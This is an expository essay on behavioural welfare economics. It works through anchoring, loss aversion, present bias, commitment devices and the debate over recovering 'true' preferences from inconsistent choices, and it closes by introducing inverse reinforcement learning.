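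Both answers now come from a shortcut, and at least one is a mistake. But that verdict follows from Jaspersen and Ragin's assumption that expected utility is the correct value. Better evidence would come from changing the anchor without changing the gamble. Suppose the experimenter lists the 30% chance of $10 as two separate 15% chances. If the person counts three prizes, the anchor falls to $23.33 and the final value to $32.50. Hardly anyone would defend paying $2.50 less for the same gamble because one prize is listed on two lines. Experiments find that splitting outcomes in this way affects choices, which the model can explain but a simple taste for certainty can't.

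With two outcomes, Jaspersen and Ragin's model gives the same predictions as Enke and Graeber's, but the two explain differently why people end up near the middle. Enke and Graeber treat it as a sensible response to being unsure, while Jaspersen and Ragin treat it as a way to avoid the arithmetic. Incomplete adjustment did badly in Röseler and colleagues' tests with time limits, but those tests were about rivers and distances and didn't involve combining prizes with probabilities.

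### Owning and losing

People tend to ask more for an item they own than they would pay to buy it. Economists call this gap the *endowment effect* and often attribute it to loss aversion. Complexity explains it poorly, because pricing a mug involves no probabilities or arithmetic. Confusion about the procedure doesn't explain it either.

Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner for drinking coffee, and she counts losing it double, so she asks for $10. Whether she is right to refuse $8 depends on how she would feel after the sale. If she would miss the mug as much as she expects, and avoiding that feeling is worth another $5 to her, selling would leave her $2 worse off. If she wouldn't miss it, refusing costs her $3.

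The endowment effect differs from an anchor because, by Bernheim and Rangel's test, a person's ownership of a mug is part of the outcome and not just a feature of how she chose. She still loses the mug if a friend sells it for her. A buyer who offers $5 and an owner who asks for $10 can both be right, because only the owner has a mug to lose. The case for treating loss aversion as a preference is weaker when the "loss" exists only in the wording, as in the disease problem, and weakest in Oprea's mirrors, where people who understood the rule turned down free money.

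Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 that analysts who advise people should correct for loss aversion and probability weighting. In medical decisions, for example, an adviser asks questions to find out how much a patient values each outcome, then uses expected utility to recommend a treatment. If the patient's answers don't follow expected utility, the adviser will infer the wrong values.

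A patient with a bad knee might be offered an operation that could cure him or leave him unable to walk, and say he would accept it only if the chance of a cure were at least 90%. If a cure is worth 1 and being unable to walk is worth 0, expected utility theory implies that his present condition is worth 0.90. But if he sees being unable to walk as a loss from his present condition, and losses count double, the value u of that condition satisfies 0.9 × (1 − u) = 2 × 0.1 × u, so it is only about 0.82. For an operation with an 85% chance of success, a surgeon using the uncorrected value would not operate, but one using the value corrected for loss aversion would.

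In Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's experiment, two methods of questioning that should have given the same utilities gave different ones, and the correction removed the discrepancy. This is good evidence that loss aversion and probability weighting had distorted the answers as measures of expected utility. The correction also treats the patient's extra dislike of losing as a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show that it is one. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker suggested using the correction when an adviser can't go back and resolve the conflict with the patient. That restriction is sensible, because this patient wouldn't expect his surgeon to halve the weight given to his fear of never walking again.

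One objection is that the patient may dread the operation for weeks and, if it fails, suffer more than someone who has never been able to walk. If so, the doubled weight is partly an accurate forecast, and an adviser who removes it ignores some of the patient's suffering. The adviser could ask people whose operations failed how bad it turned out to be, but their answers would be as hard to interpret as the colostomy patients' happiness ratings.

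## Present bias: error, temptation or a change of mind

Choices between now and later are hard to interpret because the same person can face the same options at two different times and choose differently. Norma plans in the morning to eat salad, then orders pizza at lunch. Economists call her present-biased, but they disagree about why she switches. She may be making a mistake, giving in to a temptation that would have been unpleasant to resist, or changing her mind.

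### Impatience and reversal

The standard model allows for impatience. A person multiplies the value of anything that happens k days from now by δᵏ, where the daily discount factor δ is usually a little below 1. Suppose Norma's δ is 0.8, and a task would take 10 units of effort today and bring 12 units of benefit tomorrow. On the day of the task, it is worth −10 + 0.8 × 12 = −0.4 to her, so she doesn't do it. The day before, it is worth 0.8 × −0.4 = −0.32, so she doesn't plan to do it either. She is extremely impatient, but her impatience alone is not an anomaly because her plan and her action agree.

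The *beta-delta model*, which the economist David Laibson applied to saving and self-control in the 1990s, adds a second number:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the value of what happens today, u₁ the value of what happens tomorrow, and so on. If β is below 1, everything in the future counts for less than the same thing today, on top of any ordinary impatience. Suppose Norma has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, so she doesn't mind waiting from one future day to the next. The day before the task, its cost and benefit both lie in the future, so it is worth 0.7 × (−10 + 12) = +1.4 and she plans to do it. On the day, the cost is immediate and β no longer reduces it, so the task is worth −10 + 0.7 × 12 = −1.6 and she doesn't do it.

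A single choice can't separate present bias (β) from ordinary impatience (δ). Someone who takes £100 today over £110 next week may be present-biased, impatient or short of cash. Researchers have to offer the same trade-off with different delays to see whether the choice reverses.

The consequences depend on whether Norma foresees the reversal. Suppose she can do the task on any day she likes. If she expects to follow her plans, doing it tomorrow seems worth 1.4 and doing it today −1.6, so she puts it off. Tomorrow she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. Economists call such a person *naive*, and she can procrastinate for years while sincerely intending to start the next day. A *sophisticated* person with the same β knows that she will refuse again tomorrow, so she has a reason to commit herself today to doing the task. Other people fall between the two. They know they have a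 problem but underestimate it, so they act on β but predict their own behaviour with a higher number, β̃.

### Which day to believe

Many economists would say that Norma should do the task. They use the *long-run criterion*, which judges her choices as if β were 1. By that standard the task is worth −10 + 12 = 2, and skipping it leaves her 2 worse off. One argument for the criterion is that she would want to do the task if asked a day, a month or a year ahead, and disagrees only on the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel mention another argument, that a choice made at a distance from the experience doesn't trigger whatever makes self-control fail.

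But they also give the opposite argument, that people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and may intellectualise too much from a distance. It also doesn't count for much that Norma holds the same view on all the earlier days, since she doesn't have to do the work on any of them. Someone who resolves every New Year to go running at six but stays in bed every morning doesn't make the resolution wiser by repeating it.

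Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't settle this, so they are prepared to treat the day of the choice as a frame and to rank two options only if Norma's choice between them never reverses. At a cost of 10, she would choose to do the task on both days if its benefit were above 10/0.7, or about 14.3, and on neither day if it were below 10. For benefits between those figures, including the 12 in the example, their approach doesn't rank doing the task against skipping it. The long-run criterion does, by discarding the choice she makes on the day of the task, and anyone who uses it needs a reason to discard that choice instead of the earlier one.

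Norma may also have learned something. If she slept badly and the task will now cost her 13, she was right to plan it and is right to drop it. But surprises like this should sometimes go the other way, and she should wake up full of energy and do more than she planned. If people nearly always do less, chance surprises can't be the whole explanation. People might also regularly underestimate how tired or busy they will be. The economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors separated this optimism from present bias by studying how people respond to information about their own past choices. Their results rule out present bias as the only cause of reversals, and are consistent with optimism.

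If optimism is the cause, Norma's plan rests on a false belief about the cost, and the long-run criterion wrongly favours that plan over her better-informed later choice. Cerrone et al. (2026) cite a theoretical result by Strack and Taubinsky that shows how hard it is to rule out optimism. If researchers know only which option people picked in advance and which they picked on the day, they can explain the same reversals with several different assumptions about what people learned in between. Measuring how strongly people prefer an option, for instance in money, can help.

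### When resisting is unpleasant

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 in which Norma doesn't have to disagree with herself at all. She simply finds it unpleasant to resist temptation. Her ranking covers whole menus as well as meals:

value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

Here u is how good a meal is for her apart from any temptation, and v is how tempting it is. She chooses the meal with the highest u + v. Suppose salad has a u of 10 and a v of 1, and pizza has a u of 6 and a v of 4. A menu with only salad is worth 11 − 1 = 10. If pizza is also available, she still eats salad, because its total of 11 is higher than pizza's 10, but the menu is worth only 11 − 4 = 7. Having to resist the pizza makes her worse off by 3.

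She would therefore be right to walk to a café that doesn't serve pizza, if the walk made her worse off by less than 3. Her wish for a shorter menu is an anomaly in the standard model, where an extra option can't make anyone worse off. But the wish isn't a mistake, and it doesn't show that she expects to break her plan, since she would eat salad in either place.

If the pizza is more tempting, with a v of 6, she eats it, because 12 is more than 11. The menu is then worth 12 − 6 = 6. Resisting would leave her with 11 − 6 = 5, so once she is in the restaurant, eating the pizza is her best choice.

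The two models can disagree about whether a policy helps her. Suppose the government taxes pizza, which lowers its u by 2 but leaves it just as tempting. Pizza now scores 10, so she eats salad and ends up with 5 instead of the 6 she would have had without the tax. Her diet has improved, but she is worse off. Under the long-run criterion, the same change in her lunch would count as a success, because that criterion leaves out the effort of resisting. Under both models, she would be better off at a café with no pizza.

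### Work and money

Many experiments on present bias have asked people to choose between sums of money, but these choices are a poor test of it. Someone who takes $20 today can spend it later, and someone who can borrow can spend a later payment before it arrives. People may also take the money now because they doubt the experimenter will pay them later.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by having people divide up dull work. They recruited 102 students at Berkeley for seven weeks and analysed the choices of the 80 who finished and whose answers varied enough to be informative. The tasks were copying out blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, each taking a little under a minute. In week 1 the students divided the work between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates, so that one task done in week 2 might replace half a task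 in week 3, or one and a half. In week 2, just before starting work, they divided it again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw decided which of their answers counted. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, however they had divided the work.

In week 1 the students assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came, they cut this to 24.1, a fall of about 9%, which corresponds to a β of 0.89. Augenblick and colleagues also had the students divide cash between dates, and handed over immediate payments in the laboratory. For cash, β was between 0.97 and 0.99, which indicates almost no present bias. Students who were present-biased about work were no more likely than the others to be present-biased about money.

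The averages combine students who behaved in opposite ways. The researchers estimate that 56% of the students were present-biased about work, but 29% did the opposite and took on more work as it drew near. It would be odd to explain the first group's reversals as a failure of self-control and leave the second group's unexplained. Some reversals in both directions were probably slips or changes of mind.

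Cerrone et al. found a similar contrast in a three-day online experiment that 115 people completed. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do that day and on later days, at rates from 1p to 9p per task. All the pay arrived on the third day, so the researchers could tell whether people wanted to delay the work or get the money sooner. Participants assigned 14% more tasks to later days than to the same day. Estimates of β were between 0.70 and 0.79 for work and between 0.95 and 1.09 for money.

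The contrast is less sharp in the literature as a whole. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget between dates, as in Augenblick and colleagues' study. People are present-biased on average, but the estimates vary widely, mainly according to whether the reward is money or something else. Researchers also appear to have modestly over-reported present bias, and the type of reward makes less difference after correcting for this.

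The usual experiments may also understate present bias. In most of them, each decision has only a small chance of counting, so even work due "today" is unlikely to happen. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to count. If other researchers confirm this, the β of 0.89 among the Berkeley students may be a poor guide to how people behave when they really are about to start work.

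### Hard sums that look like impatience

Experiments with money show another pattern that economists have often taken as a sign of present bias. People seem very impatient over short waits and much more patient over long ones. Someone might treat a payment as worth 20% less if it comes in a month, but only 30% less if it comes in a year. That is a discount of 20% a month over the short wait and about 3% a month over the long one. Economists call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting*. The pattern could reflect a special liking for immediate rewards, but it would also arise if people found delays hard to value and subtracted a similar amount for any delay.

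Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay, much as Oprea had removed the risk from gambles. Instead of a payment due in twelve months, they asked people to value $50 that was shrunk by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹² ≈ $30.64, and any other answer can only lose money. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. Their apparent impatience declined 86% as strongly as in ordinary questions about delay. Fitting the beta-delta model to these answers would give a β of 0.85, although nobody had to wait.

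The 500 people in this part of the study answered both kinds of question, and those who gave low values in one kind tended to give low values in the other (correlation 0.34). In a separate experiment, people who were sure of their answers and repeated them when asked again showed only a tenth as much hyperbolic discounting as everyone else. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who worry about making mistakes are twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Most people with a settled preference for immediate money would presumably ignore such advice.

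This is strong evidence that much hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake, but such a mistake doesn't explain the reversals. Enke and colleagues also asked people to choose between an immediate payment and a later one, then moved both payments back by several months. People became slightly more patient, as the beta-delta model predicts. In the version with shrinking payments, the equivalent change had the opposite effect. Difficulty with the sums can't easily explain the Berkeley students' behaviour either. Weeks 2 and 3 are seven days apart whether the students decide in week 1 or week 2, so if they misjudged what a seven-day delay was worth, they should have misjudged it the same way both times.

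### Tying one's own hands

If people pay to restrict their later choices, they seem to be siding with their earlier plans. In week 4 of the Berkeley experiment, the students could choose whether their advance decisions or their later ones would probably count. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 favoured the advance decisions. That is not far from the half expected by chance, but those 47 had earlier cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. This suggests that at least some of them knew they tended to cut back and wanted to prevent it. Hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents for the commitment, which may have been sensible, since the average reversal moved only about two minutes of work.

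Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found much stronger reason to doubt that choosing commitment reveals self-knowledge. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the obvious reason to choose it is to motivate oneself to go.

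| Visits needed for the $80 | Took the conditional offer | Average loss to those who took it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | 64% | $7.91 |
| At least 12 | 49% | $18.69 |
| At least 16 | 32% | $10.51 |

Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 to go to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. A self-control problem would not easily explain both choices. Checks on the data suggest that people had not just misread one contract as the other. The researchers think many people only roughly knew what the contracts were worth to them, and some may have felt that they ought to say yes. When a randomly chosen group was told how often they had gone to the gym in the past, and that members tended to overestimate their visits, fewer of them chose to commit to going more.

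The losses in the table come from a model that counts extra exercise as a benefit and skipping the gym out of present bias as a harm. So even on the view most favourable to commitment, the contracts left people who took them worse off on average. The contracts did get people to the gym, but many people missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going and then crammed in too many visits at the end.

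Partial self-knowledge can cause the same trouble. Suppose Norma thinks her β is 0.8 when it is really 0.7. She expects the task to be worth −10 + 0.8 × 12 = −0.4 on the day, so she agrees to pay a fine of 1 the day after the task is due if she skips it. She expects the fine to feel like a loss of 0.8, enough to make her work. On the day, the task is worth −1.6 and the fine feels like a loss of only 0.7, so she skips the task and pays. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own instalment plans and their own penalties for breaking them. Saving rose substantially on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

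### False forecasts

Carrera and colleagues estimated that gym members had an average β of 0.55 but predicted their own behaviour as if it were 0.84. Someone with those numbers would expect to do Norma's task, since −10 + 0.84 × 12 = +0.08. When the day came, the task would be worth −10 + 0.55 × 12 = −3.4, and they wouldn't do it. The information about past visits lowered the predicted β from 0.86 to 0.78, so it removed only part of the error. The participants in Cerrone et al.'s experiment predicted their own behaviour more accurately. They expected to assign 3.1 more tasks to a later day than to the present one, and the actual difference was 4.2.

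A false forecast of this kind can lead to a choice that anyone would count as a mistake. Suppose a gym charges $70 a month or $10 a visit. Norma buys the monthly membership because she expects to go nine times, but she goes four times, which would have cost her $40. She has wasted $30, whether we judge by her preferences when she made the plan or when she stayed at home. If she had her past attendance to go by, this is a characterisation failure in Bernheim's sense, because she misunderstood what would follow from buying the membership. But if she bought it to make each visit free and give herself one less excuse to stay at home, the $30 might be a reasonable price for going four times instead of twice.

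Economists disagree about whether the five missed visits were also mistakes. Carrera and colleagues estimate that present bias does about $4.40 of harm for each visit a person skips because of it. They multiply the long-run benefit of a visit, $9.66, by the share of it that people ignore on the day, 1 − β. The figure is useful to a government that has already decided to trust people's plans. If people's view on the day is the right one, the harm is zero on the same data. And if Norma stays at home because going has become a miserable struggle with herself, a subsidy that gets her to the gym could leave her worse off. Neither an economist nor a machine can tell which of these is true just from seeing that she didn't go.

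## Whether there is a consistent preference beneath the mistakes

We can tell that Norma wasted $30 on her gym membership just by comparing two bills. Most other verdicts assume that the person has a consistent preference beneath the mistake. The buyer who offered $25 for chocolates after thinking of 60 made a mistake only if some other price, such as $20, was right for her all along. A surgeon who corrects a patient's answers for loss aversion assumes that the patient has an undistorted view of his knee. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether people have such preferences.

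### Preference purification

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover the preferences beneath people's mistakes *preference purification*. When a person's choices conflict, the analyst treats some of them as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without the reasoning errors behind them, and judges policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin did this when they replaced a gambler's false belief about a coin with the true odds. Manzini and Mariotti defend the general approach of starting from a model of how people choose.

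The idea that people have consistent preferences beneath their mistakes is attractive because it seems to let people help others without imposing their own values. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate may be doing the child good, but the child really wants more and isn't making a mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* popularised steering people's choices without taking options away, instead aim to make adults better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

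Hausman's account of preference helps explain why purified preferences should be consistent. He thinks preferring fruit to cake means judging fruit better after considering everything one thinks is relevant. Unlike feelings, judgements can contradict each other. Someone might judge fruit better when the fruit is at the front of the counter, and cake better when the cake is at the front. If position is no reason to value either, the two judgements can't both be right.

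Purification works well in some cases. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the approach but accepts that a household may be making a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for energy. Competing suppliers sell the same product, and people often miss the cheapest deal because the tariffs are complicated. As with the American firm's health plans, the analyst can rank the tariffs by cost alone.

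### A rational agent in a faulty shell

No such ranking exists for a coffee mug. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. Hearing that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we still don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. To answer by purification, we must assume that each student has a price that the wording doesn't affect and that correct reasoning would uncover.

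In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that looking for a consistent preference beneath people's mistakes treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it bad information, miscalculates and fails to carry out its decisions. They don't accuse anyone of believing this literally, but they object to the assumption that people have a lasting capacity to form consistent preferences by reasoning without error, which they see no general reason to accept.

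Psychology provides little support for the idea that a consistent preference lies beneath the mistakes. If shoppers buy whatever is most prominent, psychologists can explain this by showing that prominence attracts attention and that people give more weight to what they attend to. This accounts equally well for a shopper choosing cake one day and fruit the next, and calling either choice "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Some economists might identify the rational agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind, which many psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic part. But the reflective part probably evolved later and mostly helps when the automatic part gets into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no obvious reason why it should be able to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

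This argument alone isn't decisive, because a standard for judging an answer need not explain how people reach it. The rules of arithmetic don't describe how children multiply, but they still show that 7 × 8 isn't 54. A defender of purification therefore needs a comparable standard for preferences, and Infante and colleagues complain that nobody has provided one. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, for instance, correct people's decision weights as though those people had misjudged the probabilities. But someone who gives Allais's answers has just read that the chance of winning nothing is 1%, and would say so if asked. Expected utility roughly predicts what people choose, but this doesn't show that they try to calculate it and make mistakes. Oprea's mirrors are different, because $22.50 is the right answer whatever the participant's tastes.

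### The flawless reasoner

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to examine whether correct reasoning would produce consistent preferences. Joe goes to a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently and would pay a little extra to have it. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, SuperReasoner's choices show what Joe really wants. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it was on the counter.

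SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that the fruit was better, he could easily resist the cake. But these facts may not settle how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, and more computing power won't help if there is no answer. He still has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. His choices could therefore vary with the display, just as Joe's do, without error.

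SuperReasoner could protect his money without preferring either food. This answers the objection that the cafeteria could use a money pump on him, by moving the food around and charging him for each swap. He would foresee this and could refuse to make repeated swaps.

Another objection is that a rational person must be able to rank any two options. SuperReasoner could meet this requirement by picking a ranking at random and sticking to it. But he would have invented that ranking, so the cafeteria couldn't discover it by studying Joe. The thought experiment shows that a person can have unlimited reasoning power and still lack the single ranking that purification needs. It doesn't prove that the display would sway a flawless reasoner, because no one has observed such a person.

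### Correcting errors without an inner agent

Hausman replied in 2016 that we can identify Joe's mistake without imagining an agent inside him. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought this was enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and that eating the cake is therefore a mistake.

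But Joe's regrets may depend on the situation too. Infante and colleagues imagine him looking at his waistline in the mirror and regretting the cake. If he had brought too little money to the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. He values health, small pleasures, sticking to resolutions and being spontaneous, and he weighs them differently in different situations. If we asked him which situation brings out his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was at the time.

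By the time of *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman had largely accepted the criticism and agreed that Thaler and Sunstein rely on an inner rational agent. He still thinks mistakes that come from false beliefs are easy to explain. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine and didn't want poison, so we need only correct her belief to see that she chose badly by her own standards.

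His friend Mary is a harder case. She is borderline diabetic, and she took a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regretted it the next morning. She had no false belief about the mousse, so Hausman no longer looks for a purified preference against it. He relies instead on rules of thumb such as "fruit is a healthier dessert than mousse" and "it is good to be healthier". A cafeteria can put fruit at the front on that basis, because many customers will probably benefit and anyone who wants cake can still take it.

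This is a sensible way to arrange a counter, but it no longer judges people's choices by their own preferences. It also works only where a good rule of thumb exists. Most people would agree that fruit is healthier than mousse, but there is no such rule for deciding whether a box of chocolates is worth $16 or $25 to a particular buyer.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. An analyst can then ask which preferences would fit together without assuming that an agent inside the person is working them out. However, more than one set of preferences may fit.

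### Which attitudes are a person's own

Johanna Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that purified preferences face a dilemma. If they are already in people's minds, anyone who departs from them is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of everyone who gives Allais's answers. If they are only what people *would* prefer in better circumstances, they may have nothing to do with what people want now. For example, someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to deny books to someone who knows less.

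Thoma's solution is to treat *direct desires*, rather than preferences between whole options, as the person's basic interests. Direct desires are attitudes to features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose, and can make mistakes in doing so. In *Reply to Hausman* (2024), Thoma similarly argues that people's real attitudes are mostly partial evaluations of particular features, rather than overall rankings of everything they might buy.

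Suppose Joe scores cake at 8 for pleasure and 2 for health, and fruit at 5 and 6. If health counts for 30% of his decision, cake wins 6.2 to 5.3. If it counts for 60%, fruit wins 5.6 to 4.4. Joe may care about health without having an exact weight in mind. If any weight from 30% to 60% is compatible with what he wants, he makes no mistake by taking cake one day and fruit the next. But if the cake is stale and scores only 4 for pleasure, fruit wins at every weight in that range. Taking the stale cake because it is at the front would be a mistake by Joe's own standards.

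Thoma uses this account to defend Bernheim and Rangel, whom Infante and colleagues had grouped with the purifiers. If Joe always chooses fruit over stale cake, his desires probably determine how he ranks them. If his choice between fruit and fresh cake changes with the display, and he understands both options, his desires may not be precise enough to determine a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel leave such pairs unranked because there may be no ranking to find, and they don't have to assume that either choice was irrational.

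Bernheim answered Sugden in 2021. His method discards a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, but it doesn't assume that the remaining choices will agree with each other. He adds that researchers can detect misunderstandings not only with quizzes but also by studying memory, attention and learning, or by seeing whether people will pay for information. For example, someone offered $10 growing by 6% a day for 15 days might pay to learn the final amount. If the same person wouldn't pay to learn the interest rate behind an offer of $24 in 15 days, they evidently think the second description tells them what they need to know.

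This reply answers the charge that Bernheim relies on an inner rational agent, but he still has to make some judgements about what people really care about, because he has to separate direct judgements about ends from indirect judgements about means. In a 2020 article called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein objects that almost all the judgements regulators deal with are indirect, so Bernheim's deference to direct ones protects very little. Sunstein also thinks people's ends can make their lives go worse, for example by leading them to die early for too little in return.

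Even the buyer's offer for the chocolates depends partly on indirect judgement. She judges directly how much she enjoys the taste, but her price also depends on what else she could do with the money. If she offers $25 because she has forgotten that the same money would buy a meal she would like more, she has misunderstood part of the choice. Reminding her might narrow the gap between her offers, even though she already knew everything about the chocolates.

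In *The precision fallacy* (2026), Thoma goes further against purification. She grants, for the sake of argument, that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, and argues that their present preferences may still have no single correct version. Imagine someone choosing between three flats at the same rent:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
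| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats, C, D and E. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger still and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is even closer to nature. The standard theory requires her to change at least one of these preferences, but doesn't specify which. If her desires don't determine that either, an economist who picks a ranking for her has not discovered what she wants. Thoma calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the precision fallacy. The example is also a problem for purification based on structural rationality, because several different rankings of the flats would be equally coherent.

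### Declining to look for the mistake

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who devised the model of temptation with costly self-control, don't think economists need a theory of error. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that economics is about choices, and that evidence about mental processes can't refute models that don't describe those processes. On this view, a preference is part of a model that accounts for what people choose, not a hidden standard that their choices might fail to meet.

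For many purposes, a model that predicts people's choices is enough. A shop that wants to know how many boxes of chocolates it will sell after advertising a high "usual price" needs to know how that number affects demand, but not what the chocolates are really worth to anyone. If a model without the number predicts badly, the economist can add it. But a friend buying the chocolates on someone else's behalf needs to know how much to spend. Even if the model accurately predicts what that person would pay after seeing each number, the friend can't tell from the predictions which one to follow.

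Robert Sugden wants economists to make recommendations without working out which option is best for each person. According to his *opportunity criterion*, people are better off when they have all their previous options and at least one more. Suppose the buyer has £5 and the price of a chocolate bar falls from £2 to £1. She can still keep her £5 or leave the shop with a bar and £3, but now she can also leave with a bar and £4. Her opportunities have grown, whatever number she has just heard and whether or not she buys the bar.

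Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a planner who looks after them. Joe may know that the display affects his choice and still want the cafeteria to sell him whatever he picks. He can coherently want this without having a settled ranking of cake and fruit. Thoma replies that the failure of purification doesn't by itself justify giving up all comparisons between options, since Bernheim and Rangel can still compare some of them.

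Sugden's opportunity criterion has most trouble with options that people would rather not have. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, adding pizza to the menu can make Norma worse off even if she still eats salad, because she has to resist the pizza. Under Sugden's criterion, the added pizza is still a gain. A defender could say that the opportunities Norma should have include choosing a café that doesn't serve pizza. But if every café adds it, she can no longer choose the menu she wanted, even though every menu has grown.

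### The number and the display

These views differ on the buyer who offers $25 after the number 60 and $16 after the number 4, and on Joe, who takes cake only when it is at the front.

| View | The buyer's two offers | Joe's cake |
|---|---|---|
| Preference purification | She has one right price, so at least one offer is a mistake | He has one true ranking, which the display hides |
| Infante and colleagues | She may have no right price for economists to recover | Sound reasoning may not rank cake and fruit |
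| Hausman | A false belief could make an offer a mistake, but no rule of thumb supplies the price | Fruit is usually the better choice because it is healthier |
| Bernheim, as Thoma defends him | Without a misunderstanding, the chocolates are worth between $16 and $25 to her | Without a misunderstanding, cake and fruit stay unranked |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | The number may help to predict what she pays | The display may help to predict what he eats |
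| Sugden | A lower price gives her more opportunity after either number | Both foods should stay on sale, and the criterion doesn't say which goes first |

Part of the disagreement is about facts. If purification is right about the buyer, clearing up her misunderstandings should bring her two offers together. An experimenter could give some people the high number and others the low one, let everyone taste the chocolates, tell them the number was random, and remind them what else the money would buy. If both groups then settled near $20, and the same people gave similar prices a week later after seeing the opposite number, it would be reasonable to think they had a price all along. If the groups stayed near $25 and $16, a range would be more plausible. The experimenter would also need to include people who had not yet named a price, since those in the noise experiments may have stuck to the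 first price they gave.

Researchers would need to test a case like Joe's in more than one mood. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. More of them chose unhealthy snacks when they decided in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than when they decided after lunch, even if the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Researchers could show workers like these both of their choices and ask them to reconsider, once after lunch and once in the late afternoon. If they endorsed the same snack both times, that would be some evidence of a settled preference. If they defended the apple after lunch and the chocolate bar when hungry, their choices would still conflict after reflection. An experimenter who asked them only after lunch might wrongly conclude that they really wanted the apple.

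No result would settle the other parts of the disagreement. Even if Joe chose fruit every time he thought about it, Sugden could deny that this gives anyone the authority to steer him towards it. Hausman could support putting the fruit at the front even if Joe never made up his mind, because it is probably better for most customers.

Someone acting for another person may also need a single answer before the evidence is available. Infante and colleagues allow this, as long as nobody treats the answer as a discovery. They compare it to mapping unemployment when some job seekers have two homes. The economist has to assign each person to one place on the map, but doesn't claim to have found out where they truly live. Similarly, a friend sent to buy the chocolates could reasonably set a limit of $20, roughly halfway between $16 and $25, without telling the buyer afterwards that $20 was what she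 had really wanted to pay.

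## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

Someone who guesses that a friend would pay $20 for a box of chocolates can ask her whether the guess is right. Computer scientists have tried to build programs that infer what people want only from what they do, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and the program learns to behave in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program looks at someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

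Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped that solving it would help to model how people and animals learn, and would let a program use the inferred rewards to perform a task well itself. A reward function is often much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation, and it can apply to situations nobody has demonstrated. For example, a program that learns that a driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anything can use this on a new road, where having memorised her steering wouldn't help.

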